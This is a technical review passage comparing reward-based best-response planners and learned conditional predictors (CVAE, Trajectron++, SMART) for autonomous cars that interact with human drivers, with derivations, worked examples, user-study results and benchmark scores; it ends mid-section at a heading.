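At $0°$ the driver is selfish and at $45°$ weighs both equally. The probability of the driver's recent movements is the exponential of their total reward divided by $Z(\alpha)$, and the system updates its estimate of the angle as it observes new movements. Because the angle enters through a sine and a cosine, the guarantee of a single best fit, which holds for linear weights, does not automatically apply. The exponential model is used only to estimate the angle. A separate neural network generates possible future trajectories from that estimate, the traffic history and the robot car's planned path.

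## The case for planning against a best-responding human

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) observe that a self-driving car changes what nearby drivers do, whether or not its software accounts for this. They argue that the software should use the effect. Their planner treats the other driver's reaction as part of the dynamics of the driving system. The car cannot set that reaction directly, but it can bring it about by moving in a certain way.

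### From a game to a control problem

The full problem is a two-player game. At every time step the driver and the robot car act simultaneously, and their actions together determine the next physical state. Both players can see the cars' positions and speeds, but not each other's reward weights. To find an equilibrium, the robot would have to reason about the driver's weights and about what the driver believes the robot's weights are.

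Sadigh's thesis, which describes the 2016 work in detail, gives two reasons for not solving this game. Solving it takes too much computation even when states and actions come from finite lists, and there was no known method for continuous ones such as steering angles. People also do not solve games in everyday tasks. Faster computers could remove the first obstacle, but an exact solution would still poorly predict drivers who do not reason that way.

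The group therefore simplifies the game, first by separating learning from planning. It learns the reward weights from recorded driving, and the planner then treats them as the true weights of every driver the car meets. (In the group's later work, the car probes whether a driver is paying attention.) The planner also uses model predictive control, so it has to predict the driver only a few steps ahead.

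The boldest simplification is to treat the driver as if they knew the robot car's plan. In its general form, the model assumes that the driver extrapolates the robot's past movements into a guess $\tilde u_R$ about the rest of the horizon and best-responds to that guess. The group then sets the guess equal to the robot's actual plan, $\tilde u_R=u_R$, arguing that people can extrapolate well enough over a short horizon. This is plausible when the robot has already begun to drift across the lane marking, but less so when it will begin to swerve half a second from now, because its past movements contain no sign of the swerve.

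This leaves a control problem with a single decision-maker. Engineers call such a system *underactuated*, meaning that the controller moves some parts directly and others only through their connection to those parts, as a crane operator moves a hanging load by moving the trolley. The robot car sets its own steering and acceleration, and these determine the driver's steering and acceleration through the best response.

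### Five features and one driver

The group designed the five features of the driver's reward by hand. In the formulas below, $d$ is a distance, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are scaling constants, $v$ is the driver's speed and $v_{\max}$ is the speed limit.

| Feature | Form | What it leads the modelled driver to do |
|---|---|---|
| Road edges | proportional to $c_1 e^{-c_2d^2}$, with $d$ the distance to the edge | Stay on the road |
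| Lane centre | the same form, with $d$ the distance to the middle of the lane | Keep to a lane |
| Speed | $(v-v_{\max})^2$ | Drive close to the limit |
| Heading | product of the car's heading and the road's direction | Point along the road |
| Other car | a Gaussian around the robot car, stretched along its heading | Keep clear, especially in front of it and behind it |

The cars follow a simple model of motion, with steering $u_1$ and acceleration $u_2$ as inputs. The heading changes at the rate $v\,u_1$ and the speed $v$ at the rate $u_2-\mu v$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient.

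The demonstrations came from one person driving in a simulator among several autonomous cars. The group fitted the weights with Levine and Koltun's local method, which requires only that small changes to the recorded driving would not have improved it. The autonomous cars followed precomputed routes, so none of them reacted to the driver or tried to influence the driver, but the planner later had to predict reactions to a car that did both.

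### How the driver's reply shifts with the plan

The robot's problem contains the driver's problem inside it, because the software scores each plan $u_R$ together with the driver's best response $u_H^*(x_0,u_R)$. To improve a candidate plan, the software needs to know how the robot's reward $R_R$ changes when the plan changes a little. A change in the plan has a direct effect and an effect through the driver, which the chain rule adds together:

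$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}.$$

Software can differentiate $R_R$ with respect to either party's actions by routine methods. The difficult factor is $\partial u_H^*/\partial u_R$, the change in the driver's best response, because $u_H^*$ is the output of an optimisation and has no formula of its own. Implicit differentiation gets around this. At the driver's best response, the slope of the driver's reward is zero:

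$$\frac{\partial R_H}{\partial u_H}\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big)=0 .$$

This equation holds whatever the robot plans, so its left side stays at zero as $u_R$ varies. Differentiating it with respect to $u_R$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}=0,$$

and therefore

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}.$$

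The bracketed term measures how sharply the driver's reward peaks at the best response, and so how much reward the driver loses by deviating from it. The other factor measures how much the robot's plan shifts the driver's reward in favour of a different action.

A toy case with one number for each party shows what the term does. Let $u_R$ be how far the robot edges into the driver's lane and $u_H$ the driver's acceleration. Suppose the driver's reward is

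$$R_H=-\tfrac12u_H^2-\tfrac32(u_H+2u_R)^2 ,$$

where the first part is a wish to keep the present speed and the second a wish to brake in proportion to the intrusion. The second derivative in $u_H$ is $-4$ and the mixed derivative is $-6$, so the formula gives a response of $-1.5$: each extra unit of intrusion brings 1.5 units of braking. Let the robot's reward be $R_R=-u_H-u_R^2$, so that it gains when the driver slows down and pays for leaving its own lane. Its total derivative is $-2u_R+1.5$, which is zero at $u_R=0.75$. Without the influence term the derivative would be $-2u_R$, and the robot would stay where it was.

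The driver's weights therefore determine how much influence the planner predicts the robot will have on the driver. If the weight on the intrusion falls from 3 to 1, the response weakens to $-1$ and the robot moves over by only 0.5. But doubling both of the driver's weights leaves the response at $-1.5$. In the maximum-entropy fit, the overall size of the weights reflects how consistently drivers choose the better action. Because that size cancels in the formula here, it has no effect on the predicted response.

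The derivation requires a smooth reward and a best response strictly within the limits on steering and braking. It also follows only one peak of the driver's reward as that peak moves, so the derivative contains no information about other peaks.

The planner uses this gradient in L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature to estimate how far away the peak is, which requires computing and inverting a large matrix of second derivatives. L-BFGS instead estimates the curvature from how the gradient changed over the last few steps. In each round, the planner solves for the driver's best response to the current plan, computes the gradient and takes a step. It stops at a plan that no small change would improve, which may not be the best plan overall.

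Sadigh's thesis describes the result as close to real time. The planner has to solve the driver's problem again every time the robot's plan changes. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey that covers the same formulation, still lists this nesting as a source of added complexity.

### Merging, blocking and reversing

The group first ran the planner against a simulated driver who behaved exactly as the model assumes. In the control condition, the robot's reward resembled the one learned from the human driver, so the robot avoided collisions and drove fast. In the experimental condition, the designers added a term to the robot's reward for something they wanted the human to do.

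One term added to the robot's reward was the negative square of the human's speed. With this term, the robot car moved from the next lane to in front of the human, predicting that the human would brake. A second term rewarded the robot when the human was toward the left or the right of the road. The robot started ahead in the same lane and placed itself across two lanes so that the human moved into the third. At an intersection, a term that rewarded letting the human cross first led the robot to back up slightly, predicting that the human would go ahead.

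The designers had specified the outcome they wanted in each case, which makes the discovery of a manoeuvre less remarkable, even though nobody had written a rule that reversing means "after you". Runs in which the robot was rewarded only for quick progress to a destination are better evidence that coordination can emerge by itself. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows the robot merging ahead of the human, whom it predicts will brake. When the planner treats the human as a moving obstacle, the robot merges behind. Only the model of the human differs, so the more efficient merge comes from predicting the human's reaction.

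The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), also reports a car that inches forward at an intersection to find out whether it can go through. Human drivers do this too, and other drivers understand what it means.

### Ten drivers in a simulator

Simulations with a driver who always best-responds could not test whether real people do, so the group recruited ten licensed drivers, two women and eight men, each with at least two years' experience. They drove through the same three scenarios in a two-dimensional simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. The group hypothesized that people would do more of what the added term rewarded when the robot planned for it.

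| Intended effect | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the human down | Square of the human's speed | Lower than in the control condition, $F(1,160)=228.54$, $p<0.0001$ |
| Move the human left or right | Sideways position | Differed by condition, $F(2,227)=55.58$, $p<0.0001$ |
| Let the human cross first | Who crossed first | Human first more often, $\chi^2(1,129)=106.41$, $p<0.0001$ |

In the lane-change scenario, follow-up tests showed a shift in the intended direction for both left ($p<0.0001$) and right ($p<0.001$). The effects are large and hard to attribute to chance, although the many observations come from only ten people.

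The statistics show that the robot could change people's driving in a chosen direction, but they are weaker evidence that people best-respond. Almost any sensible model would predict that a driver slows down when a car pulls in just ahead, or goes first when the other car reverses. The study compared two rewards for the robot under the same model of the human, so it did not test that model against an alternative. The recorded speeds changed in the same direction as the ideal simulated driver's but did not match them. That may be enough for a planner that needs only the direction of the reaction. But a planner that merges into a gap that will exist only if the driver brakes hard enough also needs the size of the reaction, and overestimating it could cause a collision.

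Sadigh states several limits. The human model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios", where a driver has a reason to frustrate the robot. Real roads would require more attention to safety and a longer horizon than the simulator did. Drivers also differ, and Sadigh calls planning with a probabilistic model, instead of the most probable human actions, an important next step. Sadigh considers the largest limit to be that the planner handles only one human driver. With several, each reacts to the others as well as to the robot, and how to set up the problem is not obvious.

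### Why model what people want

A planner could skip rewards and learn directly from recordings what people do in each situation. Dragan's *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction* describes this as treating humans as "black-box policies" and contrasts it with treating them as "intent-driven agents". Every learning method needs an inductive bias, an assumption that favours some explanations of the data over others, and Dragan proposes assuming that humans have intent. Before the planner sees any recordings, this assumption rules out many conceivable ways of driving, such as braking only when the car alongside is at an even-numbered distance.

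A model with only a few weights is practical because it needs little data. The driving model has five, and one person's driving was enough to fit them. An engineer can also read the weights and change them by hand. To model a distracted driver in the later work on attention, the group lowered the weight on avoiding other cars. A neural network that has learned human responses from examples cannot be changed as simply.

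A more important benefit is that a learned reward can generalise to new situations. A planner searches many possible robot plans, and good ones may look unlike anything in the recordings. A method that has only learned which human actions followed which robot actions has little basis for predicting how people will respond to a new manoeuvre. A reward can still be evaluated there, since a driver who dislikes being close to other cars will presumably still dislike it when a car reverses or straddles two lanes. Sadigh's demonstrations included only cars on fixed routes, but the fitted reward still predicted the direction in which people reacted to a car trying to influence them.

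This works only as far as the features capture what matters to people in the new situation. A robot that reverses at a junction takes people into states that no demonstrator visited, where Gleave and Toyer's warning about ambiguous rewards applies. A driver might stop because they think the reversing car is faulty. None of the five features could represent that belief, and the data would not have revealed the omission. The study with ten drivers provides some evidence that the reward works for three manoeuvres, but it does not establish that the reward generalises to others.

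Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) extended the approach from cars to a mobile robot crossing a person's path indoors. They again modelled the person as an optimal agent with a reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning, but added discrete modes of behaviour and let the robot signal through a device worn by the person. The planner chose movements and signals together.

### The case for influencing people

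A car that never plans to influence people influences them anyway, which is part of the answer to the concern that planning to change someone's behaviour can sound manipulative. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) point out that people may start to drive aggressively around a car that always yields. This can happen without anyone having chosen it. In a contribution to the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020), Sadigh describes cars that plan for influence as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer".

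Whether the influence is benign depends on the robot's reward, which its designers write. Sagheb and colleagues define a robot's behaviour as influential if it changes the human's policy and raises the robot's expected reward. The definition does not require the human to benefit. The same equations produce a car that backs up to let someone through and a car that cuts in to slow someone down. The approach makes the intended effect explicit, so a regulator could at least inspect it, but it gives no reason to choose the considerate behaviour.

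Sagheb and colleagues also tested whether influence lasts. They ran a planner with this nested structure against 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, with twelve encounters in each. The robot was rewarded for slowing the human down without a collision. At first people yielded. By the last encounter, the online participants chose to pass significantly more often ($p<0.001$), and the drivers in the simulator travelled significantly further along the road ($p<0.001$). The online roundabout was an exception, because people had rarely yielded there even at the start.

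Poorly fitted weights probably don't explain the change, because the robot's model of the human used the same score that participants saw on the screen, with points gained for progress and lost for crashes. Participants had also practised to an expert level, so the change was probably not just growing skill at the controls. More likely, they learned what to expect of the robot and stopped giving way to it. The setting exaggerates the problem, since the robot's only objective was to hold people up and a driver who crashes in a simulator loses only points. But commuters who meet the same fleet of cars every morning would have a similar opportunity to learn.

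A theoretical result suggests one reason why a best-responding person might stop cooperating. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) studies a leader who commits to a whole plan at the start and then solves the game again partway through. The new solution generally differs from the rest of the original plan, a property called *time inconsistency*. Suppose that a robot car gets a driver to brake by planning to cut in sharply. Once the driver has braked, the car may score better with a gentler move. Model predictive control solves the game again at every step, so the car rarely carries out the plan to which the driver is supposedly responding. The paper proves that under such replanning, a leader who knows the follower's true best response can end up with a higher total cost than one who holds a mistaken belief. Its simulations of collision avoidance suggest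 that such cases are not rare.

### Planners that keep the structure

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as common to model the human's reward and then choose robot actions that steer the person. Recent planners mostly keep the robot as leader and the human as follower, but change the model of how the human responds.

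The controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) searches a list of candidate actions for the leader without using gradients. It finds the follower's best reply to each action, then picks the action with the best result for the leader. A switch determines which car leads. If two replies are equally good for the follower, the controller assumes the follower will choose the one that is better for the leader. In a lane swap where the driver is indifferent between braking and accelerating, a leading robot would therefore plan as if the driver will brake.

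*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) treats the human's role, leader or follower, as uncertain. A follower does not know the leader's plan and chooses the action with the best worst case, which means yielding. A leader assumes that the other driver will yield and goes ahead. The robot estimates the probability that the human has each role and updates it from the human's movements. It also predicts that the human may change roles after seeing what the robot does, so its plan branches into two possible futures and then into four, with a limit on the probability of a collision. The method allows for both orders of passing and keeps a reward-based model of each, but He and colleagues tested it only in a simulated intersection.

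Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, fit a model with nine interpretable features, including speed, jerk and the time gap to the car ahead, to recorded highway traffic. Their lane-changing car plans on the assumption that the other driver will infer its preferences from its movements and respond accordingly. Adding this exchange of information to the model reduced its prediction error for mandatory lane changes by up to 20%. Unlike the 2016 study, this one tests predictions against drivers in ordinary traffic.

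*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) responds most directly to fading influence. Its planner still treats the human as the indirectly controlled part of an underactuated system, and still uses a weighted sum of features and short plans. But it replaces the exact best response with a Boltzmann-rational human, and it lets the weights change with the human's belief about how readily the robot yields. A driver who thinks the robot will always give way puts more weight on progress and less on safety. The planner can act unpredictably to stop this belief from settling, or transparently to build trust.

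Over twenty simulated merges, an ordinary Stackelberg planner lost its influence on the human driver, while the unpredictable version of the new planner kept it. Mun and colleagues had programmed the simulated human to exploit predictable robots, which partly explains this result. Their study with 30 people is more informative, although it left out the Stackelberg planner. Each person drove through twenty merges with each of three versions of the new planner. People increasingly exploited the transparent version, but gave it a median trust rating of 5 out of 7, compared with 2 for the unpredictable version. A third version, which switched between the two behaviors, kept people yielding about as well as the unpredictable one and received a median trust rating of 3. People still felt less comfortable with it than with the transparent version.

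## The case for learning the distribution of human responses directly

Reward-based planners start from an assumption about what people want. Schmerling and colleagues instead train a neural network on recordings of people interacting. They call this approach phenomenological because it describes what drivers do without explaining why.

### Five requirements

Schmerling and colleagues want a human model for planning to meet five requirements:

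1. It predicts human actions conditional on what the robot is about to do.
2. It works on a time scale of about one second. Deciding whether to turn at a junction takes longer, and emergency braking has to happen within milliseconds.
3. It can represent several modes, because each may call for a different robot plan.
4. It uses the history of the encounter, which may hold clues to a driver's experience, mood or attention.
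5. It stays separate from the robot's objective, so that engineers can inspect the predictions and change the robot's goals without retraining the model.

Sadigh's planner also conditions on the robot's plan, plans only a short way ahead and keeps the human model separate from the robot's reward, so the two approaches differ mainly in how they handle modes and history.

Schmerling and colleagues make three objections to reward-based models. Best-response planning assumes a single outcome for each robot plan. They consider this dangerous and cite a 2016 accident report on a Google self-driving car. Reward-based models are also Markovian unless engineers add history to the state. Finally, although a reward with enough complex features could fit any behaviour, researchers usually use a few features that people can interpret.

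### How the network represents a response

The network is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which learns a distribution over outputs $y$ given inputs $x$. The input $x$ contains both cars' states and actions since the encounter began, plus the robot's candidate actions for the next 1.5 seconds. The output $y$ is the human driver's acceleration, along and across the road, at each of the 15 time steps in that period.

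An encoder first condenses $x$. It is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. From this summary the network computes probabilities for a hidden variable $z$, which can take a limited number of values. Ivanovic, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction*, a tutorial from the same group, give the number as 25. Each value of $z$ can stand for a mode, such as braking or accelerating, and the full prediction is a weighted sum over them:

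$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

A second recurrent network, the decoder, then builds the response one time step at a time:

$$p(y\mid x,z)=\prod_{i=1}^{15}p\big(y_i\mid x,z,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\big).$$

To sample a complete response, the program draws $z$ once and then runs the decoder for 15 steps. At each step the decoder outputs a mixture of several Gaussians over the driver's next acceleration, and the program draws a value from the mixture and feeds it into the next step. Every factor in the model is already a normalized probability distribution, so the model needs no partition function.

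Without the recurrence, the model would need a separate value of $z$ for each time a driver might brake, such as the third step or the fourth. The mixtures allow for abrupt changes. At the next step, a driver about to lift their foot off the throttle will either keep accelerating or stop accelerating, and a single Gaussian would put much of its probability between the two.

Schmerling and colleagues compared versions of the network on trials not used for training. Adding $z$ improved the fit only slightly, and in the example they show, its values separated predictions by how soon the driver would stop accelerating. With a single Gaussian at each step, the network could not predict sudden changes, so much of its ability to represent distinct outcomes came from the decoder. Training does not force any value of $z$ to correspond to "brake" or "accelerate". Ivanovic and colleagues report that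 the network gives significant probability to only a few of the 25 values at a time.

Training aims to make $\log p(y\mid x)$ as high as possible on the recordings. Most values of $z$ contribute almost nothing to a given response, so a third network, $q(z\mid x,y)$, looks at the actual response and estimates which values could have produced it. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the sum and applying Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound:

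$$\log p(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\sum_z q(z\mid x,y)\log p(y\mid x,z)\;-\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the recorded response. The second penalises $q$ for giving weight to modes to which the encoder gave low probability beforehand. Suppose the encoder gives braking a probability of 0.6 and accelerating 0.4, and the recorded response has density 0.5 under braking and 0.01 under accelerating. Then $p(y\mid x)=0.304$ and its logarithm is $-1.19$. If $q$ assigns 0.9 to braking, the bound is $-1.31$. The bound rises to $-1.19$ when $q$ assigns 0.987, the correct probability of braking given the response. Training adjusts all three networks together to raise the bound, and the planner later uses only the encoder and decoder.

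### 1,105 lane swaps

Public driving datasets contained too few lane swaps, so the group collected its own data in a driving simulator. Nineteen pairs of people completed 1,105 trials. Each pair had 135 metres of straight road in which to swap lanes and could not talk to each other. Each trial lasted about five seconds and provided roughly 35 moments from which to predict either driver, which gives about 77,000 training examples. Examples from the same trial overlap heavily, so together they contain far less information than 77,000 independent examples would.

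The first car started at 29 metres per second and the other at the same speed or 2 metres per second faster or slower. When the speeds differed, the faster car started behind, at a distance that would bring it level after one, two or three seconds if neither driver reacted. The table gives the share of trials in which the car from the left lane passed in front.

| Time until the cars would be level | Left car slower | Equal speeds | Left car faster |
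|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | – | 38.2% | – |
| 1 second | 7.2% | – | 85.7% |
| 2 seconds | 13.1% | – | 76.2% |
| 3 seconds | 23.6% | – | 66.7% |

Always predicting the more common order would be wrong in 38% of the trials at equal speeds, and in 7% even in the most predictable condition. The group chose these starting positions to make the order ambiguous, so the figures don't indicate how often real merges are this uncertain. The figures also pool all the pairs of drivers, so some of the variation may come from drivers with different but consistent habits, although a robot that has only just met a driver would not yet know that driver's habits.

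### Scoring 4,096 plans

The planner looks for the robot actions with the lowest expected cost,

$$\min_{u_R}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{15}\gamma^i J_i\Big],\qquad \gamma=0.9,$$

where $J_i$ is the cost at step $i$ and the expectation runs over the human responses that the network predicts for that plan. The cost penalises near-collisions, hard acceleration and distance from the target lane, with the lane penalty growing as the road runs out. It also rewards the robot when the two cars are moving apart lengthwise. Schmerling and colleagues call this objective "rather ad hoc", because a plan of 1.5 seconds needs some hint of what is worth having afterwards.

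A robot that minimizes expected cost over the driver's possible responses can choose a different action from one that considers only the most likely response. Suppose accelerating has a cost of 10 if the driver brakes and 200 if the driver holds their speed, and waiting has a cost of 40. With a 70% chance of braking, the expected cost of accelerating is $0.7\times10+0.3\times200=67$, so the robot waits. A planner that predicted only braking, the more likely response, would compare 10 with 40 and accelerate.

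The planner divides the 1.5 seconds into five windows of 0.3 seconds. In each window, the robot has eight options: one of four accelerations (0, 4, −3 or −6 metres per second squared) combined with steering towards either lane. The robot is already carrying out the first window's action while the planner runs, so the planner only chooses actions for the last four, which gives $8^4=4{,}096$ possible sequences. It draws 16 human responses for each sequence and averages the costs, then rescores the best 32 sequences with 1,024 responses each. In total, it simulates 98,304 futures in about 0.25 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

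Sixteen responses give only a rough estimate. If a plan has a 5% chance of causing a collision, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 will include one. The second round, with 1,024 responses, would almost certainly include one, but it would still miss a one-in-a-thousand collision 36% of the time. Schmerling and colleagues claim that their sampling covers all possible modes within the planning horizon. That is fair for common responses, but rare and dangerous ones can be missed even if the network has learned their probabilities correctly.

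### Trials with human drivers

The group then let people swap lanes with the robot car in the simulator. In one recorded decision, the network predicted that the driver would probably accelerate if the robot braked and slow down if the robot accelerated hard. The robot did neither, because waiting had the lowest expected cost. In another trial the driver did little at first, and the robot edged towards the lane divider, expecting the driver to yield. When a different driver kept accelerating, the robot braked and let them pass.

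Schmerling and colleagues describe these trials qualitatively and give no success rate, because they consider good behaviour in a lane swap "near-impossible to reliably quantify". They did not compare their system with a best-response planner or any other planner based on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The trials therefore show that the system works in real time with people, but not that it drives better than those planners. A planner that predicted only one outcome might also have braked for the persistent driver, since it too would replan as the driver kept accelerating. Schmerling and colleagues concede that the lane swap "may not require such powerful tools".

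They also describe the robot as "essentially blind to what it has not seen in the data". The recordings contain only people interacting with other people, so if drivers learn that a robot car gives way and begin to exploit it, they may behave in ways that no training example contains. Ivanovic and colleagues grant that reward-based methods, by contrast, can transfer to unseen tasks.

### Plans that predict a response without causing it

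Training on recorded encounters creates another problem. The network's input includes what the other driver does over the next 1.5 seconds, which the robot's plan will later replace. But those actions include the driver's reactions to the person whose response the network has to predict.

Suppose that half of all drivers intend to yield, and that the other driver notices this and accelerates in 90% of encounters with a yielding driver, but accelerates in only 20% of the rest. Yielding drivers then account for 82% of the encounters in which the other driver accelerates, so a network trained on this data predicts an 82% chance of being let through after accelerating. A robot that accelerates regardless of whether the driver intends to yield would be let through only half the time.

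Ivanovic and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind may confuse correlation with causation. As remedies, they mention gathering data that separates the two and running a safety controller beneath the planner. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about action-conditioned prediction in general and asks researchers to state the assumptions behind any stronger causal claim.

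### A full-scale car with a safety controller

In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) built such a controller and tested it with the planner on X1, a full-size experimental car. They argue that the planner cannot ensure safety alone because its predictions are only probabilities, the network may miss rare dangerous actions, and replanning about three times a second is too slow for emergencies.

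Their controller relies on a set of relative positions and speeds from which a hostile driver could force a collision whatever the robot did. Computing this set took about 70 hours and produced a value $V$ for every situation, the gap between the cars that the robot could still preserve against the worst possible driving. The car follows the planner until $V$ falls to 0.05. The controller, which runs 100 times a second, then permits only steering and braking that should keep the car safe, and picks the permitted action closest to the plan.

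In the tests, a person drove either a virtual car, using a joystick, or a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car, and deliberately swerved towards X1. The group reduced the average speed from 28 to 8 metres per second, and to 4 with the small car. X1 avoided collisions and swerved less violently than with a controller that ignored the plan in emergencies. However, $V$ dipped below zero, in one case falling from about 0.5 to −0.3 in a few tenths of a second. A value of −0.3 means that the cars would overlap by 30 centimetres in the worst case. The stored values were computed as if X1 could turn its wheels instantly, but turning them from one extreme to the other takes about two seconds. Because the drivers defied the predictions on purpose, the tests provide evidence about the safety controller but little about the accuracy of the learned model.

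### Conditional predictors in later planners

The CVAE grew into Trajectron++, which handles changing numbers of road users and takes maps as input. On the nuScenes driving dataset, Ivanovic and colleagues report that its average error is 0.07 metres one second ahead, compared with 0.32 for a constant-velocity forecast. Four seconds ahead, the errors are 2.20 and 2.73 metres. Such tests compare forecasts with recordings, and Wang and colleagues warn that a better score does not necessarily make the whole system drive better.

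Closed-loop tests address this by letting the planner drive a simulated car, so that its decisions affect what happens next. The most common is nuPlan, which scores safety, progress and comfort. *DTPP* (Huang, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) used it to test a planner built around a transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input are relevant to one another. The transformer takes a tree of up to 30 possible robot trajectories and predicts a response to each. A mask prevents the prediction for any moment from using the robot's later movements, which removes one source of the confusion between cause and correlation.

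Pavone, a co-author of the 2017 paper, also worked on this planner, which uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning for a different purpose. Here the method fits the cost function that the robot uses to choose among its own plans, so that the plan closest to a human driver's gets a high probability. There are at most 30 candidate plans, so the partition function is a sum of at most 30 terms.

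*HYPE* (Yu, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) predicts which cells of a grid other road users will occupy if the robot follows each of three proposed trajectories. In a test of 200 scenarios, conditioning the prediction on the proposed trajectory cut collisions from three (1.5%) to one (0.5%). Planning took 0.66 seconds, more than twice as long as in the 2017 system.

Diffusion models generate trajectories by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses one to produce joint futures for the robot and nearby vehicles, which share their first four seconds and then diverge. The Diffusion Planner in *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) also generates trajectories for the robot and its neighbours jointly. In a joint sample, the robot's movements fit with everyone else's, so the sample does not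 directly predict what others would do if the robot kept to a particular plan. The diffusion model of Zhou and colleagues takes the robot's plan as input, but they evaluated it on recorded highway traffic.

Most recently, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) used SMART in *INTERACT*. SMART is a transformer that predicts traffic the way a language model predicts text, with half-second pieces of movement instead of words. Their method starts with five distinct robot plans. At each step, it replaces the robot's predicted movement with the planned one, and SMART predicts how the other vehicles continue from there. They call this exact conditioning, but it is closer to imposing the plan, which is what a planner needs. The other vehicles' movements at each step depend only on what has already happened, so the robot's later actions cannot affect them. The forecast can still be wrong because the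 recordings lack cues such as eye contact. The planner then refines each plan while keeping it close to the original, assuming that others will react to similar plans in the same way.

Distelzweig and colleagues list these nuPlan scores, out of 100, for traffic that reacts to the robot:

| Planner | Forecast of other road users | 200 dynamic scenarios | Val14, 1,118 scenarios | 30 lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
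| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | Constant velocity | 91.50 | 92.12 | 61.55 |
| Huang and colleagues | Transformer, given the plan | 89.78 | 66.09 | 67.88 |
| Yu and colleagues | Occupancy grid, given the plan | 91.27 | 92.63 | – |
| *CoPlanner* | Diffusion, joint futures | – | 93.13 | – |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | SMART, given the plan | 94.65 | 93.18 | 89.07 |

Small differences in Val14 scores mean little. Yu and colleagues list a score of 93.20 for PDM-Closed, which would put it ahead of their own planner, and 85.91 for Huang and colleagues' planner.

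Most of the 27-point gap between the first and last planners in lane changes has causes other than conditional prediction. When Distelzweig and colleagues gave their own planner constant-velocity forecasts, it still scored 85.3, and with learned forecasts that ignored the robot's plan it scored 84.7. Conditioning on the robot's plan therefore added about four points in lane changes, and it made no real difference on a set of difficult general scenarios.

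These results also provide little evidence about whether a planner should weigh several responses to the same plan, because the planners of Huang and of Distelzweig and colleagues predict only one response to each plan. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*. Their planner samples several responses to each candidate plan, as the 2017 planner did, but uses SMART to do so. They compared it with versions that used only the most likely response or ignored the robot's plan.

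| Result | Several responses to each plan | Most likely response to each plan | Several futures, ignoring the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges completed, adjacent lane | 75% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Collisions, on-ramp | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Collisions, left turn | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Deadlocks, left turn | 5% | 20% | 15% |

Predicting a single reaction led to more collisions than ignoring reactions. This fits Trautman's warning that a robot becomes dangerous when it expects others to give way, and it supports keeping the less convenient responses in the forecast. But each figure comes from at most 20 runs, and a planner with a 10% chance of collision per run would still have a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without one.

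No person drove in any of these later closed-loop tests. According to *MISTY* (2026), nuPlan's reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts speed and distance. Mustafa and colleagues varied how cooperative their simulated drivers were, but used a related model. The scores measure how well planners handle traffic that obeys a car-following rule, and human drivers may respond differently.

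## The case for keeping the reward model and planning over its full distribution

Schmerling and colleagues object that a best-response planner plans for a single predicted outcome. The exponential model behind that planner gives every trajectory some probability, and the reward can have several peaks. A defender of the model can therefore keep the reward and change the planner to use the whole distribution.

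With the robot's plan $u_R$ fixed, the model gives the driver's actions the density

$$p(u_H\mid x_0,u_R)=\frac{e^{R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H)}}{Z(x_0,u_R)} .$$

Suppose the reward has several well-separated peaks, one for each mode. Levine and Koltun apply the Laplace approximation only around the demonstration. Applying it at every peak gives the total probability of each mode:

$$P_k\approx\frac{e^{R_k}\,|{-H_k}|^{-1/2}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}\,|{-H_j}|^{-1/2}},$$

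where $R_k$ is the reward at peak $k$ and $H_k$ is the Hessian there. In the lane swap, if the best way of braking scores one point higher than the best way of accelerating and the two peaks have the same shape, the model gives braking 73% and accelerating 27%. A planner can then average the cost of its plan over both responses, as Schmerling and colleagues do with samples from their network. The practical difficulty is finding the peaks and estimating how much probability surrounds each one.

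### Passing on the left or the right

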